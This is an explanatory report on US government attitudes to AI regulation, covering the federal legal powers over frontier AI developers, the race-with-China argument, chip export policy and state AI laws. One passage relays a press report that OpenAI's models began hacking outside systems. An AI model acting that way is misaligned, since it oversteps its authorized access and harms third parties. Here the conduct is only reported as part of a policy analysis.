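# US government attitudes to AI regulation and the legal powers it holds over AI companies

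## How AI companies are governed without a federal AI statute

The United States has no federal statute written for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are instead subject to laws that Congress passed for other purposes: export controls, defense procurement rules, the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, consumer protection law and the criminal code. The president and the agencies under him hold most of the legal powers over these companies, and state governments hold some of the rest.

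Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has mostly treated AI rules as an obstacle in a contest with China. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's main order on frontier models, credits American leadership partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Trump signed it as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Ten days later, although Congress had passed no AI statute, the Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. That same month, according to press reports collected by the law firm HSF Kramer, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, apparently without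 using any legal power to require it.

### Statutes, regulations, orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress passes. Every binding federal duty on a private company is based on a statute or, rarely, on the Constitution. A valid federal statute can also override conflicting state law (preemption).

A regulation is a more detailed rule that an agency writes under a power given to it by statute. An agency that wants to license AI models therefore has to find a statute that lets it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI research, discusses this requirement under the heading "Authority Must Flow From Congress." The agency usually also has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which takes months, before the rule binds anyone.

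An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how agencies use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones. Agencies must carry out Order 14409, for example, "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations," and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatened to withhold internet access grants, which legal experts told Axios could clash with the Constitution's Spending Clause, under which Congress allocates funds. Orders are also easy to undo. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

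Policy guidance is weaker still. An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, contrasts the December 2025 order, which formally directed agencies to work on state laws, with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. The framework sets out what the administration would like and does not change the order.

AI companies also make voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Abandoning such a pact breaks no law, although a public promise that misleads customers could still lead to a consumer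 protection case.

### Administrative, civil and criminal enforcement

In administrative enforcement, an agency acts without going to a judge first, by requiring a license, issuing a subpoena or removing a supplier from a list. This is the fastest route because the company generally has to comply first and argue afterwards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

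In civil enforcement, the government sues the company and has to show that its case is more likely true than not. A court can then order the company to pay money or change its conduct. Many of these cases settle before trial, and the settlement can include remedies that the statute doesn't mention.

Prosecutors enforce criminal law and must prove every element of an offense beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, that includes mens rea, the state of mind the offense requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Companies can also be prosecuted, but it is hard to attribute a state of mind to a company, and harder still to attribute one to its software.

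A single statute often combines these routes. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly help develop a biological weapon and also lets the government bring a civil suit to prevent it. Under export controls, an agency can require a license, and violators can be prosecuted. The law firm Spencer Fane says those criminal penalties compelled Anthropic to comply in June 2026.

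### Who holds which power

The White House has little direct power over private companies and works through agencies, meetings and public pressure. Under Order 14409, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design a voluntary review scheme for any "covered frontier model," a model the government designates for early review because of its cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A White House AI task force, which adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), now handles the September pact.

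The Commerce Department's export controls, run by its Bureau of Industry and Security, have constrained AI companies more than any other federal power. Another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models, but only with the developers' agreement. The administration created the center by restructuring the AI Safety Institute. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) interprets this change as a shift in federal focus from AI safety to AI security. In May 2026, three more companies agreed to let the center assess early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

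The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, deals with AI companies mainly as a customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It can set contract terms. It can also designate a supplier a supply chain risk if it finds that the supplier endangers government systems, and that designation can exclude the supplier from federal contracts. The department that buys the most capable models also judges which of them are dangerous, because the director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models count as covered frontier models.

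The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and defends other agencies in court. In Order 14409, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize identity fraud, wire fraud and hacking cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The hacking cases fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of its founding act. It can also demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. In March 2026 it issued a policy statement on AI under the December 2025 order, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors.

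Each state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies under state law and, in some states, prosecute them. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, which is a large part of why the administration wants federal law to preempt state law.

Courts can overturn any of these actions, but only when someone with a stake sues. Anthropic sued over its supply chain designation but chose not to challenge the export order. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the order after its Canadian teams lost access.

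Congress could settle most of these questions but has not yet passed a frontier AI statute. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. A law firm writing in Mondaq about the March 2026 framework expected federal policy in the interim to rely on "executive branch actions under existing authorities," especially procurement and national security, and events in June matched that expectation.

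### The 2024 survey of existing powers

Two years before the government took a model off the market, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, mapped the powers it might use. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, they set a demanding standard for "AI Oversight". The government had to be able to track and license both the hardware for frontier AI and the creation of frontier systems, and to license the systems' release. Their short answer was that existing law could not meet this standard.

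Part of the reason is a matter of principle. In the authors' view a licensing program for a transformative technology should almost never come from the executive alone, without any input from Congress. The rest comes from going through the powers one at a time. The survey covers them in eleven sections, most useful first, and each of the five that Bullock and colleagues considered most promising has a gap in it:

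- The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president demand information from industry, put government contracts first in the queue and allocate goods for national defense. Agencies had mostly used the information power for one-off industry surveys (the last one on AI dates from 1994) and the contract power to speed up production. Using it to hold production back would be unprecedented.
- Export controls can work at great speed. In August 2022 the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on certain Nvidia chips with a single "is informed" letter, which binds one company at once and skips public rulemaking. The controls generally do not reach software that a developer has published openly, however, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules on encryption code as violations of free speech.
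- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency that originates substantially abroad. It exempts "informational materials," and nobody knows whether the weights of a model, the numbers that make up a trained system, fall under that exemption.
- Conditions on federal contracts would probably survive in court. A company can escape them by not taking the money.
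- FTC enforcement proceeds case by case. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show a likely substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no countervailing benefit outweighs. The test suits fraud and data breaches better than it suits weapons development.

Other powers are more speculative. One section of the Communications Act of 1934 might let a president seize or close data centers in an emergency, but no president has ever used it. Copyright law could stop large training runs, though that is not its purpose. A developer that lost a case over a dataset of 100,000 pirated books would owe about $15 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work.

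The survey correctly rated export controls as "likely to be used further," but the case it examined at length was the government forbidding a developer to publish a model. The 2026 order instead concerned foreign nationals' access to a commercial service, and Anthropic did not sue over it, so the company did not test the free speech question in court. The survey also expected restraint in using the Defense Production Act, because recent administrations had been hesitant. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026 to obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms, over the company's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The survey focused on powers to restrain AI and gave little attention to a government that wants fewer restraints on its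 own use of the technology.

It also has no section on supply chain designations, hacking law or state attorneys general, all of which came to matter. Its aim was to identify the elements of a formal regime, whereas the administration has preferred case-by-case pressure. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the resulting process worse than formal licensing, and the progressive Center for American Progress objects that Trump controls model releases without explicit authority from Congress.

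The survey's main conclusion still holds. The government's powers turned out to be strong enough to stop a particular model for eighteen days, but that does not show they are enough to track and license a whole industry. In August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold, who co-wrote the survey, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting and the ability to investigate. "Voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient," Arnold said in a statement published by the institute, known as LawAI.

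### The levers and their use so far

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can compel | What triggers it | Use on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | A license before technology goes abroad or to a foreign national in the US | A listed item, or a letter to one company about a risky use or user | Yes: Anthropic, June 2026 |
| DPA, information power | President, through Commerce | Reports, records, answers to subpoenas | A need for information to administer the Act | Yes: reporting under Biden's order, since revoked |
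| DPA, contract and allocation powers | President, through six agencies | Priority for government orders; allocation of goods and services | A national defense need | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Supply chain risk designation | Pentagon | Exclusion from federal contracts | A finding that a supplier endangers government systems | Yes: Anthropic, 2026 |
| Contract terms | Pentagon and other buyers | Whatever the seller accepts | A company's wish for federal business | Yes: eight companies, May 2026 |
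| Emergency economic powers | President | Limits on dealings with foreigners | A declared emergency with foreign origins | By 2024, only proposed customer checks at cloud providers |
| Section 5 | FTC | Changed practices, audits, deletion of models | An unfair or deceptive practice | The cases in the 2024 survey concern firms that misused or oversold AI tools |
| Federal criminal law | Justice Department | Fines; prison for individuals | A crime, with the required mens rea | The June 2026 order targets people who hack with AI |
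| State law | State attorneys general | Documents, penalties, court orders | A suspected breach of state law | Yes: investigations |
| Voluntary agreements | White House, Commerce, NSA | Nothing, legally | The company's consent | Yes: early access and the September 2026 pact |

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
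- February 24, 2026: Hegseth threatens to use the DPA on Anthropic.
- By March 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sues.
- March 2026: The White House publishes its framework for AI legislation.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits its Mythos Preview model to selected testers because of its hacking ability.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to pre-release evaluations.
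- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Order 14409, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy, according to an AP report in Newsday.
- June 4, 2026: Two House members release a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, the subject of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- June 12, 2026: Commerce orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
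- June 25, 2026: Press reports describe the government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.
- June 26, 2026: Commerce lets a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5.
- June 30, 2026: Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and technology executives agree on the voluntary safety pact.
- September 30, 2026: Most DPA powers reach the expiry date given in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.
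- October 8, 2026: Trump announces up to $150 million in DPA money for refineries, per the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).
- December 3, 2026: The task force meets six companies, which agree to hire outside auditors by December 31, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

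## The argument that regulation would cost the United States its lead over China

The main reason Trump and his officials give for opposing new rules on AI companies is the race argument. They say rules would slow American developers and let Chinese competitors catch up, leaving the United States worse off than if it had accepted the risks.

### How officials have made the argument

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order, which does not mention China, set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." It required agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, and it gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

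Vice President JD Vance made this argument abroad on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a different argument on June 3, 2025, when his department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. He complained in a department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

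The fullest official version of this argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance," they began, and they compared it to the space race. In a speech the same day, Trump said, "If you regulate [AI] too much, you kill the source of American genius" (Fox News, 2025), and he accused Biden of having wanted to lose. He used similar language about dominance in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

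In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios extended the argument to international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He warned that governments could abandon AI out of fear, as he said they had abandoned nuclear power.

### An economic case and a geopolitical case

Officials tend to combine two arguments. One is economic and concerns jobs, investment and the cost of compliance. In Paris, Vance complained that smaller firms face "endless legal compliance costs" under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users. He attributed America's share of AI investment to its "open regulatory environment" and predicted that AI would make workers more productive and better paid.

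The geopolitical argument is about military and technological dominance. In the same speech, Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities." On September 29, 2026, Trump said the AI race would have a winner and a loser, and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

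The economic and geopolitical arguments against regulation can support opposite policies. The economic argument would be the same if China had no AI industry. Compliance costs money, and the government would weigh that cost against the harm a rule prevents, as it does for cars or medicines. In the geopolitical argument, losing the lead to China would be so harmful that serious domestic harms might be worth accepting to prevent it. But this argument also supports some restrictions that someone who mainly wants growth has reason to resist. Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China should welcome rules against model theft and be willing to see American companies lose Chinese customers.

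### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the race argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Leadership in AI decides national power.
2. China is close behind.
3. Rules slow American developers materially.
4. That delay would be enough to lose the lead.
5. Existing law and the companies' own interests take care of most of the remaining harms.
6. So new regulation of AI companies would do more harm than good.

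In this argument, "regulation" covers both a licensing system, in which a company waits for permission to train a model, and a duty to report accidents. Evidence that licensing would be expensive is only weak evidence that accident reporting would be.

### AI leadership and national power

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio argued in the Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards and get "broad economic and military benefits." Sacks told reporters on the day of publication that "in order to win the race, you need to have the biggest ecosystem," according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025). Good evidence supports the claim about military benefits. The hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 is useful to any intelligence service, and a country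 that gets such a model first can find and patch its own weaknesses before a rival finds them.

The best objection concerns what "leadership" means. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power as they slowly spread across an economy, and that being first to invent them matters less. In his account, the United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth century because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, even though Germany led in some of the most advanced science.

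The administration's own statements partly support this view. The Action Plan calls "limited and slow adoption" the bottleneck for AI, and lists distrust of the technology and a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the causes. Kratsios went further in New Delhi, saying that policy frameworks, including regulatory ones, are "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI." If that's right, some rules would add to American power, because hospitals and banks would adopt AI sooner if they knew the standards.

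Defenders can reply that AI differs from the steam engine or electricity because it can speed up its own development. A lab whose models do much of its research might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. This is the strongest reason to care about the frontier, and it helps explain Trump's remark about second place. It also strengthens the case for oversight, since a technology that improves itself that quickly would leave little time to correct mistakes. The comparison with the space race is weak because that race had a clear goal, landing on the Moon, and it's hard to say what the equivalent would be for AI.

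### How close China is

Current and former officials disagree about the size of the American lead. On June 8, 2026, Sacks, who had already left his White House post, put it at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could hand it to China, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). On September 29, Trump said "we're leading by a lot."

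The size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. The gap in the quality of published models is small. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading American systems by some months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, first among them in early December 2026. Comparisons of published models can understate the American lead because they leave out models that companies withhold from the public.

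The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only these two sites, not the two countries' total capacity.

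A lab can get near the frontier with modest hardware if it learns from models that others have built. Kratsios hinted at this in New Delhi when he said that American companies recognize "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in foreign breakthroughs. Pulling ahead, or serving hundreds of millions of users, takes far more hardware. So China is probably close enough to copy American advances quickly but less well placed to overtake the United States.

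Both officials' views of the lead pose a problem for the race argument. If Trump is right, there is time for safety tests. If the lead is as narrow as Sacks says, it is fragile, but it is this narrow after more than a year of federal policy against new AI rules, so something other than regulation must be keeping it narrow. Copying and theft are plausible causes, and security rules might slow both.

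### What rules cost developers

The GDPR was a fair example for Vance to choose. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for privacy, and the law was meant to remove those, but the economists concluded that users lost useful products too. The burden was heaviest on small developers, whom Vance said he wanted to protect.

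Compliance would take a much smaller share of a frontier developer's budget than of a start-up's. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the EU's AI Act, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, the average company among them would spend the upper estimate for setup in a little over a minute. The EU figures predate rules written for frontier models, which require more testing, but even a cost a thousand times higher would equal less than a day of that company's infrastructure spending.

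Defenders of the administration's approach have a stronger argument against regulation than the paperwork it requires. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a free-market think tank's response to the Paris speech, praises Vance for choosing "permissionless innovation" over precautionary rules. On this view, the harm comes from requiring companies to get approval. Regulators are blamed if they approve a dangerous product, but hardly anyone notices if they block a useful one, so they tend to refuse. A company that doesn't know how long approval will take may not start the project.

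This reply has force against licensing, but less against duties that involve no waiting, such as outside audits, incident reports or published safety plans. The leading developers have already accepted some of these. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies signing the September 2026 accord were already taking some of its measures in some form or had previously promised to. A law that requires what a company already does adds little burden unless the company had planned to stop doing it.

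Kratsios and Vance both argue that safety rules entrench incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers. The GDPR study suggests that this can happen. Lawmakers can avoid much of this effect by applying a rule only above a threshold of revenue or computing power, which exempts the start-ups and graduate students Vance mentioned in Paris.

### Whether the delay would lose the lead

Suppose a rule does cause delay. How much it matters depends on what the rule holds up.

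The voluntary review under Order 14409 can last up to 30 days. If Congress made a 30-day review compulsory, every model would reach customers a month late, and the US lead in released products would shrink by a month, or 11% to 17% of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks described. This loss would not grow with each model, provided that the developer kept training the next one during the review.

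Delays would add up, however, if each model had to pass review before work on its successor could begin. After three generations the developer would be three months behind schedule, a third to a half of the lead. A rule that kept a company from using its own new model for research would have a similar effect, and the delay would grow as AI does more of the research. The race argument is therefore strongest against a pause on training, weak against a short review before release, and weaker still against reporting duties.

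China also imposes mandatory delays on its own AI companies. The Chinese government has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and AI-generated images, audio and video since January 2023. Its main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on August 15, 2023. They require providers to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values." If a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilize people, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before a public launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, they prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. Since September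 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

Chinese companies work under a form of pre-release control that the United States doesn't impose, and they still produce the world's best open-weight models, so this sort of regulation is evidently compatible with staying near the frontier. Chinese labs might still have moved faster without it. The measures also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they barely affect training. Much of their purpose is political censorship, which no American safety bill needs to copy. A defender of the race argument could add that Beijing can relax its rules overnight if they start to hold companies back, while an American company has to deal with courts and private lawsuits. That difference is real, and it is a reason to write American rules narrowly.

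Premise four also assumes that Beijing will never agree to slow down or coordinate. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." An emergency channel falls far short of a mutual limit on development, and compliance with such a limit would be hard to check. But assuming that Beijing won't cooperate is not a reason to avoid finding out whether it would.

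### Existing law and company self-interest

The administration's advisers conceded in the Action Plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood." They wanted more research and testing, and they wanted regulators to explore using such tests when applying existing law. Kratsios favors rules for particular uses and sectors, with what he calls smart updates to existing frameworks. Under this approach, health regulators would oversee a hospital's AI and financial regulators would oversee a bank's.

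Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, because a model that attacks a customer would hurt their business, as would a lawsuit. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "sometimes" meant not training a model at all. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the White House gathering that "safety is how trust is earned," Basu reported.

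The best evidence on the other side comes from events that same month. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares, warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Self-interest gives a company a reason to prevent harms it expects to pay for. It gives less reason to prevent harms that fall on strangers, and very little to prevent a harm so large that the company would go bankrupt long before it compensated anyone.

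Relying on existing law also requires agencies to enforce it. Yet the Action Plan recommended a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to make sure that none pursued legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation." It also recommended that the agency seek changes to past orders on the same ground. The more an administration asks agencies to ease enforcement of existing laws, the less it can point to those laws to defend light rules.

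The companies' own disagreement is the hardest fact to reconcile with this premise. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, with independent supervision of how companies build models, industry-wide regulation and a global agreement. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像"特洛伊木马"，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026).

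Two days after Amodei's post, Vance said that it felt "a little bit weird" to have frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them," and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse." He didn't say what hidden aim he suspected, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), but in Paris he had said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

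Industries have captured their regulators before, so it is sensible to ask whether AI executives who warn of catastrophic risks are serving their own interests. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gave the best answer in *Emergency blog post*, his response to the Paris speech. He pointed out that executives have no strong incentive to raise these risks under an administration that dislikes hearing about them, yet they keep doing it. Even if their motives are suspect, their proposals may still be right, and lawmakers can read a bill to see whether it burdens small competitors.

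In mid-September, Vance also told the labs not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation, according to the Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). His complaint implies that a company can stop if it thinks its product is dangerous. But a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals that continue, so the usual remedy is a rule that binds them all at once. Vance accepts the same argument about competition between the United States and China, but seems to reject it for competition among American companies.

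### Chip sales to China

If protecting the lead over China justifies ruling out safety regulation, it should also justify restricting what American companies sell there. Advanced chips are the clearest test, because the American advantage is largest in computing power. Officials can be judged by their own commitments on this, since Vance promised in Paris to safeguard American chips, and the Action Plan called for expanded export controls to keep adversaries from getting American AI technology, according to the PYMNTS article *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

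The record since then runs in both directions:

- In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip that the company had designed to comply with earlier controls.
- In July 2025 the administration reversed itself and said it would grant the licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.
- On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, to approved Chinese customers. The government would take 25%. Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.
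- In January 2026 Commerce wrote this into its rules and began to judge H200 applications case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them.
- On November 19, 2026, a new rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips abroad.

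Lutnick told CNBC that the aim of the July reversal was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack," while keeping the best products back. This position is coherent, because every Nvidia chip sold in China is a sale that Huawei doesn't make, and developers who learn to program American chips are less likely to help build an alternative. It also fits Sacks's idea that the biggest ecosystem wins.

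This argument changes what it means to win the race. If winning means market share, a lead of a few months in capability isn't decisive and a 30-day safety review can't be a national emergency, whereas if winning means capability, selling powerful chips to the competitor seems to work against the goal. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its overseas Nvidia chips entirely. That is one company's estimate, but it implies an added delay of around six months per model, about the low end of the lead that Sacks described. Decisions about chips could plausibly change the US lead by much more than a month of testing would.

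The administration has been willing to give up some of the US lead in computing for revenue and market share, but much less willing to give up any of it for safety rules. This fits the economic argument better than the geopolitical one, though the November rule moves policy back toward the geopolitical one.

### What officials said after the spring of 2026

The administration changed how it treated frontier developers in June 2026, with the early-review order and then the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its language stayed mostly the same. On September 13, the day after Amodei's post, Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead, and the next day he called the concerns about AI risks a "hoax" and the efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). Vance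 told Americans they "should not be scared," according to Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026).

Rugaber and colleagues reported that on September 29 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did. At the day's events, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Within days he compared the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, with the official response to COVID-19, Vedomosti reported in *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

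The government's actions in June make these statements hard to take at face value. It forced two leading American models off the market, which is a heavier intervention than requiring an audit or a report. Trump's Action Plan had called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer," but eleven months later the government asked OpenAI to stagger a launch.

Keeping a model with dangerous hacking skills away from foreigners protects an American advantage, so the geopolitical argument could justify the June order even though the economic one could not. Vance has also been less absolute than Trump. He said on September 14 that he wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach. The accord that Trump signed two weeks later also left room to turn its steps into law "over time." The administration has most consistently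 opposed general rules, written in advance, that would bind the government as well as the companies. It has kept the option of intervening case by case, and there is no reason in the race argument to think that this slows developers any less than general rules would. An unpredictable order may well slow them more, because nobody can plan for it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Two large surveys asked American adults, in different ways, whether they would accept less AI regulation to keep the US lead over China. The results show how many people accept that trade, but they are a poor guide to whether regulation would cost the United States its lead.

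Gallup surveyed 3,128 Americans between April 25 and May 5, 2025, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. Respondents chose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose maintaining rules, 9% chose faster development, and the rest were unsure. Majorities of both parties' supporters chose maintaining rules.

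In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In the results, published in April 2025, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Pew also asked 1,013 AI experts, and 56% of them said not far enough.

Gallup's question is the better test because it includes a trade-off. But it doesn't mention China, and some respondents might have answered differently if Gallup had described the alternative to rules as staying ahead of China. The phrase "rules for AI safety and data security" is also easy to like, and it could mean anything from a privacy notice to a license. Both surveys predate the model withdrawals and hacking incidents of 2026. By September of that year, Democrats were using Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign.

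## Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI

State legislatures have passed most American law written specifically for AI, and since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to stop them. The three statutes that have drawn the most attention are California's and New York's, which regulate the companies that build frontier models, and Colorado's, which regulates the use of software in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure.

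### California, New York and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company doesn't follow its own published plan.

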